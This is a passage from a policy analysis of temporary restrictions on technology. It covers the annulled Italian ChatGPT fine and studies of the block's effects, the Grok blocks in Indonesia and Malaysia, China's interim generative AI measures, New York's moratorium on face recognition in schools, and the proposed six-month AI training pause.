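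The Garante had argued that Italy kept jurisdiction over violations completed before 15 February 2024 and that only continuing ones moved to Ireland. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's analysis, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), explains why the court disagreed. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the national authorities, under which every pending case moves to the new lead authority. The opinion describes itself as "mainly" about continuing violations, which the Garante took to exclude completed ones. The court took "mainly" to imply that the opinion covers other violations too. The Garante's reading would also have been circular, because an authority would have to investigate a violation to know whether it had ended, and it may investigate only if it has jurisdiction.

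The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR, and it did not hold that the 2023 block was unlawful. OpenAI had no recognised EU establishment at the time, and even now a national authority can take urgent provisional measures against a company based elsewhere in the EU. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations.

The day after the judgment, the Garante said it could not assess an appeal until it had the court's reasons. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal, and its last entry is the annulment of 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, the Italian fine was the only final decision by any European authority about ChatGPT's launch period, so its annulment leaves none.

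### Effects on work, and ways around the block

Italy's block interested economists because it removed ChatGPT from one country overnight while its neighbours kept it. The study of Stack Overflow's ban used the block as a cross-check. Three other groups have studied it directly, using the same difference-in-differences method to compare Italy with other countries.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which tracked about 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the paper. In the first two working days of the block, the chance that a user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. This is the source of the claim that the block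 halved Italian programmers' output. But releases are rare, broader measures of coding in the same paper showed no clear change, and there was no effect among users who listed no organisation.

The replacement, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers over 36,000 GitHub users and reaches a different conclusion. It compares the four working days before the block with the four after it. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the block changed this by +0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.9 to +2.1 points, so a large overall fall is very unlikely. However, users closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users (those who had joined in 2017 or later) became about 10% more likely to be active in the first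 two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, though the data do not show who was using it.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used a much longer window and found a loss.

| Study | Developers | Period | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | About 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days on each side of the block's start | Releases down about 50%, only among users with an affiliation |
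| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days on each side | No significant overall change; less experienced users more active |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, the four-week block, four weeks after | Productivity down 6.4% during the block |

Bonabi and colleagues also found that Italian developers took up fewer new programming languages during the block, and that they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more once ChatGPT returned. They argue that four days are too few to observe a process as slow as software development. That could explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall loss. It does not explain well why beginners in their study did better without ChatGPT, since Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained most from having it. Because only one country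 had a block, neither study can fully separate its effect from other things particular to Italy that month. A modest loss over the four weeks seems more plausible than a halving of output or no loss at all.

Many Italians looked for a way around the block. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On Google's index of search interest, actual searches were 52 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. The hidden entry points are harder for websites to detect. The researchers had no daily figures for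 VPN use itself, so they could not tell how many of the people searching for VPNs went on to use one.

Other evidence indicates that the block did stop some people. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, ran detection software on financial analysts' reports and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the block. Compared with foreign analysts covering the same companies, they also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. Detection software makes mistakes, but the comparison still holds if the error rate stayed the same throughout. Many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, which may be why analysts lost access when programmers at home did not. An earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that shares in the Italian companies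 most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones.

The Italian order bound OpenAI, which obeyed at once, and placed no duty on users. Workarounds still limited what the order could achieve, because OpenAI would have continued to process the data of any Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN. The studies measure what workers and investors lost because of the block, but none measures what Italians gained in privacy. The Garante did not ask for either figure before it restored access. It ended the block because of what OpenAI had done, and none of the nine conditions required a finding about ChatGPT's effects on people.

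### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The January 2026 blocks concerned a narrower and more obvious harm. Users of the social network X had been asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly naked. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January and summoned X to explain. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it on 11 January, having already sent two notices that month demanding effective safeguards. The regulator complained that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting images after Grok had made them, and said Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place.

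Just before the blocks, X had restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, and said it would keep monitoring. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after 22 days, once X had sent a letter describing its new measures. The ministry called the restoration conditional and said it would check X's claims and block Grok again if it found further violations. It is unclear whether either government has since published the results of any checks.

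Malaysia's demand was shorter than Italy's list and addressed the harm more directly. A safeguard that stops these images protects the people in the photographs, while an opt-out form may or may not protect anyone's privacy. But it is much harder to verify that a safeguard is "effective" than that a form exists. Suppose that after the changes Grok still complied with one abusive request in 200. An official who tried 100 such requests would see no failure about 61% of the time, and could honestly report that the safeguard worked. Users sending 10,000 requests would get about 50 images. The failure rate can also change whenever xAI updates the model, so a test in January is weak evidence of how Grok will behave in June.

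A clear list of demands probably did help to end the Italian block, since the alternative was to wait for the investigation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok blocks ended sooner even though the demands were vaguer. OpenAI, X and xAI all wanted to keep their users and could make the changes quickly. A list of conditions does little if the company would rather leave the market than meet them. The Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, and the block was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum article attributes this to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements.

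Restoring access quickly also left the harder questions to people with less power to settle them. In Italy, the Garante gave up its strongest means of pressure before anyone knew whether OpenAI could correct false statements about a person or lawfully train on strangers' data. The case that might have answered part of this ended over jurisdiction. Keeping ChatGPT offline until a court decided would have been worse, since Italians would have gone without it for years while other Europeans used it. The Garante could instead have restored access for a fixed period, say six months, and made renewal depend on a test of how often OpenAI managed to correct or delete false personal data. That would have given OpenAI a reason to finish the research it described as incomplete in April 2023, and the Garante a deadline for reviewing the results.

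## China's interim measures for generative AI

On 11 April 2023, the day the Garante gave OpenAI its nine conditions, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI products. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final rules three months later, changing "Measures" in the title to "Interim Measures". The rules took effect on 15 August 2023. They have no expiry date and do not require anyone to review them.

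### What the 2023 measures require

The other six agencies are responsible for economic planning, education, science, industry, policing and broadcasting. In an official Q&A, which the Fushun city police republished as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the government said it wanted to promote generative AI while dealing with false information, misuse of personal data, weak data security and bias.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English translation from AGORA, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a bank that uses a chatbot only among its own staff, or to a laboratory that has not released its model.

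Providers must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Their services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that finds illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

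Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The quoted phrase comes from older rules about internet services that people can use to spread opinions or organise.

Filing is formally only a notification, but it soon worked like a licence. The lawyers Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), call filing and security assessment the core requirements for these products. They also report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, because the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. In late August, eight companies and institutions, including Baidu and ByteDance, opened their models to the public as the first approved group, according to Asian Legal Business.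 The number had reached eleven by 4 September, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

### From the draft to the final text

The draft, which Stanford's DigiChina project translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was much stricter than the final measures. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), by the law firm Han Kun, marks every change. The table lists the main places where the agencies narrowed or softened the rules, with article numbers in brackets.

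| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products that serve the public (2) | Services to the public only; unreleased research and in-house use exempt (2) |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate (4) | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable (4) |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (7) |
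| Security assessment | Every service, before launch (6) | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (17) |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity (9) | Requirement dropped; registered users sign a service agreement (9) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Precautions for all users (10) | Precautions for minors (10) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (11) | Ban dropped (11) |
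| Unlawful output | Retrain within three months so that it does not recur (15) | Stop, remove, correct and report it; no deadline for retraining (14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover (20) | No fines of its own; regulators can suspend the service (21) |

The most important changes require companies to make an effort rather than guarantee a result. No company can guarantee that a language model's output is true, so under a strict reading of the draft, every chatbot would have been in breach. Some of the other changes matter less than they seem to. The draft's identity check was dropped, but it came from the Cybersecurity Law, which still applies. The maximum fine of 100,000 yuan, also dropped, was small for a company the size of Baidu.

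The measures also let inspectors require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give them technical help. The CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

The economic law scholar Kawashima Fujio, in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), describes the final text as a sudden turn from control towards innovation. Sun and Zeng think that comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes with ties to the industry ministry, probably explain much of the change. The agencies that promote industry also joined the CAC in issuing the measures. Comments were due by 10 May, and the official Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), records that the CAC approved the final version on 23 May. The revision therefore drew on companies' objections and predictions before anyone had operated under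 the rules.

### What "interim" means in Chinese rule-making

The Chinese word for "interim" in the title is *zanxing*, roughly "in force for the time being", which has a formal meaning for some national regulations. Under its *Regulation Regarding Procedures for the Formulation of Administrative Ordinances* (2001), the State Council, China's cabinet, uses the word in the titles of regulations it makes under a special authorisation from the national legislature. The 2023 measures are lower-ranking departmental rules, which ministries and agencies make themselves.

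The State Council's procedure for departmental rules, revised in 2017, generally calls them "provisions" or "measures" and does not define "interim." It requires departments to make a rule jointly when a subject falls to several of them and conditions are not yet ripe for a State Council regulation, which explains why seven agencies signed the measures. This suggests that the measures are standing in for a higher regulation, but the procedure sets no date for writing one.

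Reviews are largely up to the agencies. They must "clean up" their rules in good time as reform and social development require, and promptly amend or repeal those that no longer fit. The procedure allows but doesn't require them to evaluate a rule after adoption and treat the findings as an important reference. These provisions set no deadline, unlike the European Union's review clauses, and they apply whether or not a rule's title includes "interim".

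Chinese law can give "interim" a stricter meaning, as it does in Shanghai. Under 上海市人民政府's *上海市行政规范性文件管理规定* (2019), which governs the city's lower-ranking official documents, any such document with "interim" or "trial" in its title expires within two years. The issuing body must assess whether to extend it at least three months before it expires, and can generally extend it only once. The rule does not cover national measures or the city's own formal rules. If it had covered the 2023 measures, they would have lapsed in August 2025 unless the agencies had renewed them.

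Without such a deadline, interim rules can last for decades. In his late-1980s study *论法律试行的反思机制*, the legal scholar Ji Weidong counted 713 laws and national regulations published between 1979 and 1985, of which 182, about a quarter, were interim or trial versions. The interim regulation on state secrets lasted from 1951 to 1988. Even the procedure for making national regulations was interim from April 1987 until the State Council replaced it in January 2002.

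### What has changed around the measures

The agencies do not appear to have amended the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A legal database's copy from August 2026 still lists the original signatories and effective date. Most changes to the rules have come through other documents.

Technical standards supplied much of the detail missing from the measures. On 29 February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a set of basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers must not collect training data from any source whose content is more than 5% illegal or harmful. Testers must also ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. This threshold is far more realistic than the draft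 measures' requirement that all output be true.

The 2023 interim measures require providers to label generated images and video in line with rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, which took effect in January 2023. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also cover text and audio and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had registered 302 generative AI services, up from eleven in September 2023.

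The plan for a general AI law has gone less smoothly. In 2023 the government expected a draft in late 2024, according to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote a model law, which Sun and Zeng considered a likely forerunner of the official law. But the State Council's legislative plan for 2025 no longer listed an AI bill. In April 2026 the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou, in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, still described Chinese AI regulation as departmental rules and lesser documents under general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and thought the system had basically taken shape.

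If the 2023 measures were meant to last until a general law replaced them, that replacement is now further off. The standards and labelling rules also make it less urgent, since they let the agencies fix particular problems without reopening the main text. One drawback is that nobody has to ask whether the measures' basic approach is right. Qin Ruibiao argues in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* (2024) that this approach grew out of rules for earlier AI and fits large models poorly, because one general model can now support many different applications built by other companies.

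### The 2026 measures on human-like AI

The CAC used "interim" again in the title of its measures on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. It published a draft, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. On 10 April 2026, the CAC and the agencies for economic planning, industry, policing and market regulation adopted the final measures, which took effect on 15 July. The draft's title already included "interim", so this time the word can't have been a concession to companies' comments.

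The measures impose content requirements, safety assessments, steps against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The draft set thresholds for some of these duties, calling for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A CAC official quoted in Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) said the aim was sound development and regulated use. Fudan's commentary lists users' emotional dependence among the risks.

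Consultation narrowed the scope, as it had in 2023. The draft covered any product or service that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and that interacted emotionally with people. The final version, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only services that provide sustained emotional interaction. An airline's chatbot that sympathises with a passenger over a lost suitcase might have fallen under the draft but is probably outside the final measures.

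In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin call for a clearer definition with listed examples, and separate duties for companies that run a companion service and those that only supply technology for it. They also argue that the criteria for identifying vulnerable users are too simple and should take mental state into account. A lonely adult in a mental health crisis may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old.

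### Learning or discretion

Chinese legal scholars have described how interim rules could help lawmakers learn. An Chenxi's *在经验与规范之间* (2015) recommends experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try out practices, take in suggestions and turn what works into general rules. Ji similarly regards trial laws as a feedback system, which works only if people are free to criticise a rule and lawmakers hear how it performs. Ji warns that officials who expect blame may instead hide failures by finding a scapegoat, spreading responsibility so widely that nobody bears it, blaming circumstances or making the statistics look better.

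The history of one duty gives this reading some support. The 2023 draft would have required providers to guard all users against overreliance and addiction, but the final text kept that duty only for minors. In 2026, after companion services had spread, the agencies adopted measures against addiction for those services and added protection for the elderly. A rule limited to the products most likely to cause dependence is better targeted than one that also covers every translation tool and image generator. The 2023 measures also required the agencies to write further rules for different types and grades of service, which they did for companion services in 2026.

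Filing regularly gives regulators information about models and training data, which they could use in writing new rules. It is unclear how far they have done so. Visible harms and news reports about companion chatbots could have led the CAC to the same 2026 measures even if it had learned nothing from three years of filings. The 2023 measures also still do not distinguish a company that supplies a model through a programming interface from one that runs a chatbot. Both count as providers, and Dong and Wang are still asking for that kind of distinction in 2026.

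Under the State Council's procedure, departments can amend or repeal any of their rules whenever they judge it necessary, and the process is the same whether or not a rule is called "interim". The more sceptical reading is therefore wrong that the word gives officials discretion, though it is right that the word doesn't commit them to a review. The agencies didn't call the deep synthesis rules or the 2025 labelling measures "interim", although both dealt with fast-changing technology. At most, the word warns companies that the rules may change and makes a later reversal less embarrassing for the agencies.

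Chinese regulators seem to have learned more by adding new rules than by reviewing old ones. New standards and measures have corrected or extended the 2023 rules, whose text has not changed. This suggests that the text has stayed in place by default, though the agencies may have privately decided to keep it. A published evaluation, which the State Council's procedure already allows, would show which is true. For the 2026 measures, the CAC could start collecting data for such an evaluation now by asking companion services to report how long people use them, how often users heed a reminder to stop, and how many users in distress reach a human being.

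## New York's moratorium on face recognition in schools

In December 2020, New York State suspended face recognition and other biometric identification in schools. The law required a study, listed the questions it had to cover and named the official who would then decide. China's agencies, by contrast, called their measures "interim" without saying what would end them. New York's moratorium took effect and led to a decision in September 2023. The six-month pause in AI training and the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that others later proposed did not take effect.

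### Lockport's cameras

Lockport is a city of about 20,000 people near Buffalo, and its school district has eight schools. In 2016 the district asked to use $3.8 million from a state fund for school technology to buy cameras and software that could recognise faces and objects. *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation* (Coyle and Richardson, 2023) reports that the district held the required public hearing in August, during the summer break, and nobody commented. Opposition began in February 2018, after the local newspaper mentioned the plan and a parent, Jim Shultz, started writing columns against it. Coyle works for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which joined the opposition.

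The software, called AEGIS, compared the faces of people passing a camera with photographs of sex offenders, suspended staff and other adults whom the police considered a threat. *Facial recognition in Lockport schools* (Mackie, 2020) explains that staff had to verify a face match at two levels. A gun sighting needed only one confirmation before the system automatically alerted the police. The state education department made the district leave students out of the database. EdScoop's *Facial recognition finally activated at New York school district* reports that the department also delayed the system in 2019 because the district lacked adequate privacy rules. Lockport switched the system on in January 2020, and the department regarded the project as a pilot, according to the NYCLU.

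Monica Wallace, a member of the state Assembly from a neighbouring area, introduced a bill in 2019 to halt face recognition projects in schools. She wanted a statewide review before schools used children as "guinea pigs". In June 2020 the NYCLU sued the education department for approving Lockport's system. Both houses passed the bill the next month, and Governor Andrew Cuomo signed it on 22 December. By then the pandemic had closed schools and put people in masks, so Lockport's system had run normally for only a few months.

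### The end condition

The law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, bars public and private schools from buying or using biometric identification until 1 July 2022 or until the state's commissioner of education authorises it, "whichever occurs later". The ban therefore could not end before that date, and would continue indefinitely if the commissioner never authorised the technology. The law makes exceptions for fingerprint checks on job applicants and for identifying employees who have consented in writing, individually or through their union.

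The commissioner could not authorise anything until the director of the state's Office of Information Technology Services had published a report in consultation with the education department. The bill had originally assigned the report to the education department. Moving it to the technology office was sensible, because the department had approved Lockport's system and was defending that approval in court.

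The report had to cover twelve subjects:

- the privacy of students, staff and visitors
- effects on civil rights, including whether false matches were commoner for some groups
- whether the technology protected schools, and when they might use it for security
- who could receive the data
- how long schools could keep it
- the risk of a data breach
- maintenance costs
- the experience of other schools and organisations that had used the technology
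- the use of existing databases, such as those of the police
- how to audit the systems
- how to tell the public about them
- conflicts with existing law

The director also had to hold public hearings and seek the views of teachers, administrators, parents and experts in school safety, privacy and civil rights. Police representatives and the state's two public university systems were to help draft the report where practicable. But the law set no deadline for the report or the commissioner's decision, and it did not specify how much evidence of safety or benefit would be enough.

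### The technology office's study

The report appeared on 7 August 2023, thirteen months after the earliest date the ban could have ended. The office had gathered comments for more than a year, according to Newsday. New York Focus, a news site, could find only one public hearing, a 24-minute online session in October 2022. The office replied that it had complied with the law.

In the report's survey, most respondents said that biometrics had no benefits or that the risks outweighed them. Newsday describes the respondents as mainly school representatives, but Biometric Update's *Support for biometrics soft in New York schools* describes the survey as aimed mostly at parents, so it is unclear whose opinion it measured. School districts were more favorable, with 22% planning to use face recognition and another 54% open to it, according to district survey figures from the same report cited in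 the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

The office appears to have relied on published studies of accuracy rather than its own tests. It warned that false positives, in which the software matches someone to the wrong person, may be more common for people of colour, women, children, the elderly, and transgender and non-binary people. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, show how large such differences can be. Mackie gives approximate results for the algorithm behind Lockport's system, from a test that used police mugshots, but it is unclear whether the office's report included them.

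| Group | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Black | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Asian | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Native American | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |

If these rates applied to every scan in a school, and 200 Black women and 200 white men each passed a camera once a day for 180 days, the software would wrongly flag the women about 36 times in total and the men about 4 times. AEGIS's maker told Vice that the system was more than 99.9% accurate regardless of race or gender. Error rates could still differ tenfold at that level, for example if accuracy were 99.9% for one group and 99.99% for another. A NIST manager told Mackie that nobody could compare the test directly with real use, where the lighting, the camera and the staff who check each match would all affect the outcome.

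According to a passage the NYCLU quotes, the office found little information about real cases in which the technology had detected a threat and helped to prevent violence. It also pointed out that a school needs some warning that a person is dangerous before any system can recognise him. This is a serious limit, because current students carry out most school shootings and are seldom on a list of people to keep out. *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023) reports that the office accepted that safety might justify using face recognition on visitors, but thought that using it on students might not be appropriate.

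The office's privacy concerns included data breaches, the effect of constant surveillance on students' and staff's mental health, and schools that could not afford proper cybersecurity. It considered fingerprint readers less risky, partly because it is hard for a school to take someone's fingerprint without that person noticing. It also saw lower risks in some uses of face recognition, such as letting a young child unlock a tablet without a password, and would have let local schools decide on those. It said little about iris, voice, gait and DNA identification because New York schools hardly used them, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition shut out of New York State schools* reports that the office did not look at their risks.

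The office concluded that the risks of face recognition in schools "may outweigh the benefits". The Security Industry Association, whose members sell these systems, stresses that the office did not recommend a ban.

### The commissioner's decision

Betty Rosa, the education commissioner, issued her order on 27 September 2023, seven weeks after the report. The New York State Education Department (2023) published the order with her reasons, so readers can match each part to a finding.

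| Part of the order | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| No school may buy or use face recognition unless the commissioner issues a new order | Potentially more false positives for some groups; possible use without parents' consent; little evidence of prevented violence |
| Schools that bought it with the state technology fund before 20 December 2020 must stop using it and certify that they have | None of its own; this enforces the ban |
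| Each school may decide whether to use fingerprint readers | Minimal concerns or actual benefits |
| Each school may decide whether to use iris, voice, gait or DNA identification | Concerns unknown, because schools rarely or never use these tools |

A school that chooses another biometric tool must consider privacy, civil rights, the tool's effectiveness and parents' views.

Rosa treated faces and fingerprints differently, and that closely follows the evidence. If the office had found fingerprint readers as troubling as cameras, she would have had little reason to release them from the moratorium. The Security Industry Association attributes the ban on face recognition to intense pressure from the NYCLU. That pressure may well have made a ban easier to choose, but it doesn't explain why she released other tools that the NYCLU also opposed.

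Two parts of the order fit the study less well. Rosa banned face recognition even for unlocking a tablet, a use that the office would have left to schools, without explaining why in the order. She also treated missing evidence inconsistently, counting the little evidence of benefit against face recognition but releasing gait and voice identification despite a lack of evidence about their risks. Microphones and cameras can record a person's voice or walk without their knowledge, so the main reason for trusting fingerprint readers does not apply to these tools. Schools hardly used them, so keeping them under the moratorium until someone had studied them would have done little harm.

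### How well schools have complied

In a March 2021 memo, *Regarding Chapter 2 of the Laws of 2021*, the education department's chief privacy officer, Akinyemi (2021), told schools to stop using biometric tools immediately. Lockport had already turned its system off, but other districts kept buying cameras with related software, and the state helped pay for them.

In mid-2022, Miguel and Schwarz of the NYCLU reported in *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools* that the state board in charge of the technology fund had, over two years, approved at least sixteen proposals involving products from Avigilon, a camera company. Some versions of these products explicitly included face recognition. Others had an "appearance search", which analyses a person's face to find the same person in other footage, even in different clothes. The board had also approved two systems from another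 company, Verkada, whose sales material advertised a face search.

New York Focus later identified nearly 20 districts that had applied for funding for such systems. One superintendent confirmed that her schools had the search tool but said they hadn't needed it. Representatives of four districts said the state had given them no guidance. The state had not audited what schools were using, though a consultant said officials had rejected some plans because of the moratorium.

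Vendors have argued that these tools are not face recognition, but the law covers any automated tool that helps verify identity from physical characteristics, and it bans both buying and using one. On that reading, some schools violated the moratorium between 2021 and 2023, perhaps unknowingly, because the feature was part of a larger package that the state had approved.

Rosa's order only partly closes this gap. The duty to certify applies to purchases made with the state fund before 20 December 2020, and many of the disputed approvals came later. For later purchases of face recognition, the order withholds reimbursement but does not require a certificate. It is unclear how well schools have complied since 2023, and the state does not appear to have published an audit. A software update can also add face recognition to cameras a school already owns.

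### Whether the halt prevented learning

The design has two strengths. The ban continued by default, so schools could not buy systems while the office finished its overdue study. Once the report existed, a named official was accountable for any failure to act on it, which probably helps explain why she decided in seven weeks. The drawback was a wait of almost three years, during which more than 40 districts that had used biometrics before the ban had to give up most of those uses, including fingerprint payments for lunch. Separate reports on fingerprints and faces might have let schools use the harmless tools much sooner.

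A more fundamental objection is that the moratorium prevented the collection of direct evidence. Rosa cited the lack of information about real incidents, but the moratorium had stopped the first system in the state that could have supplied some. The Security Industry Association says that, in its few months of operation, Lockport's system flagged several people, including sex offenders, who had entered school grounds despite legal restrictions. If so, it did the limited job of screening visitors. Vice asked the district and the police whether the system had ever prevented an incident and got no answer. Emails Vice obtained showed that the software had mistaken broom handles for guns.

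The reply is that evidence from other settings was enough. NIST had tested about 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images, and eight schools could never have measured differences in accuracy between demographic groups as precisely. Schools elsewhere in the United States were using face recognition, and the law required the office to examine their experience. More time in Lockport would have revealed almost nothing about shootings. If each school had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a shooting each year, a figure chosen for illustration, eight schools would average one shooting every 375 years.

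The reply is convincing about shootings and about bias in the algorithms, but less so about visitors. Running the system for a year in eight schools could have shown how often it caught a barred adult, how many false alerts staff received and how reliably they dismissed them. Laboratory tests can't measure these things. The state could have learned some of this without scanning children. The law's exception for consenting employees seems to allow a trial in which staff volunteers walk past the cameras, with some of their photographs on a mock list of barred people. Reviewing Lockport's own records of alerts would have taken even less effort.

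### The ban since 2023

No later order appears to have replaced Rosa's. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published in November 2026, still lists New York as banning the technology. In WAMC's *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* (2023), the education department's privacy chief said the state might revisit the ban if face recognition "can prove itself" and overcome its problem with false positives. But the order sets no error rate that would count as proof, requires no new study and has no review date.

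The 2020 moratorium was a revisable rule, and Rosa revised it on evidence. The ban that replaced it is becoming a sticky rule. Already in 2023, an industry representative told Foss that differences in accuracy between groups were "mostly a solved problem" in the newest systems. New tests could check this, but nobody is required to look at them. A future commissioner could also probably lift the ban without any new evidence, because the law requires a report before the commissioner can authorise face recognition, and the 2023 report seems to satisfy that requirement.

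Some legislators want to remove the commissioner's choice. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), a bill introduced in March, would delete the end condition and the study, and make the ban on biometric identification permanent. The bill would keep the existing exceptions and add one for students and staff who log in to a device with a fingerprint. Schools that take fingerprints for lunch payments would have to stop again, although the technology office saw benefits in that use. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a campaign page, listed the bill as active in November.

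## The proposed six-month training pause and ten-year freeze on state AI laws

Two proposed AI moratoria, both much broader than New York's, never took effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Supporters of the pause wanted to slow the technology until rules caught up. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

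### The 2023 letter

The institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Kahn (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By early May, the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

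The pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so companies could have kept selling existing models and continued other research. The letter did not define "more powerful". A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the total computation used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation yields a better model each year. Such a limit would therefore have allowed more powerful models over time, though probably not much more powerful within six months.

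During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help governments set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and write liability rules. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but the letter named no inspector, method of checking or penalty. If laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium of unspecified length.

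The letter also left the end of the pause open. "At least" six months is a minimum, and another passage says that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The institute admitted in its FAQs that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In September 2023, a laboratory could have argued that it was free to resume and a signatory could have replied that the work was unfinished, and the letter gave nobody the authority to settle the dispute.

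### The case for a pause, and the objections

The best argument for a joint pause is that a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. The institute believed that companies would like to pause but feared this outcome. In an invented example, two laboratories each gain 3 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 4 and its rival gains nothing. Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and each gains 2 instead of 3.

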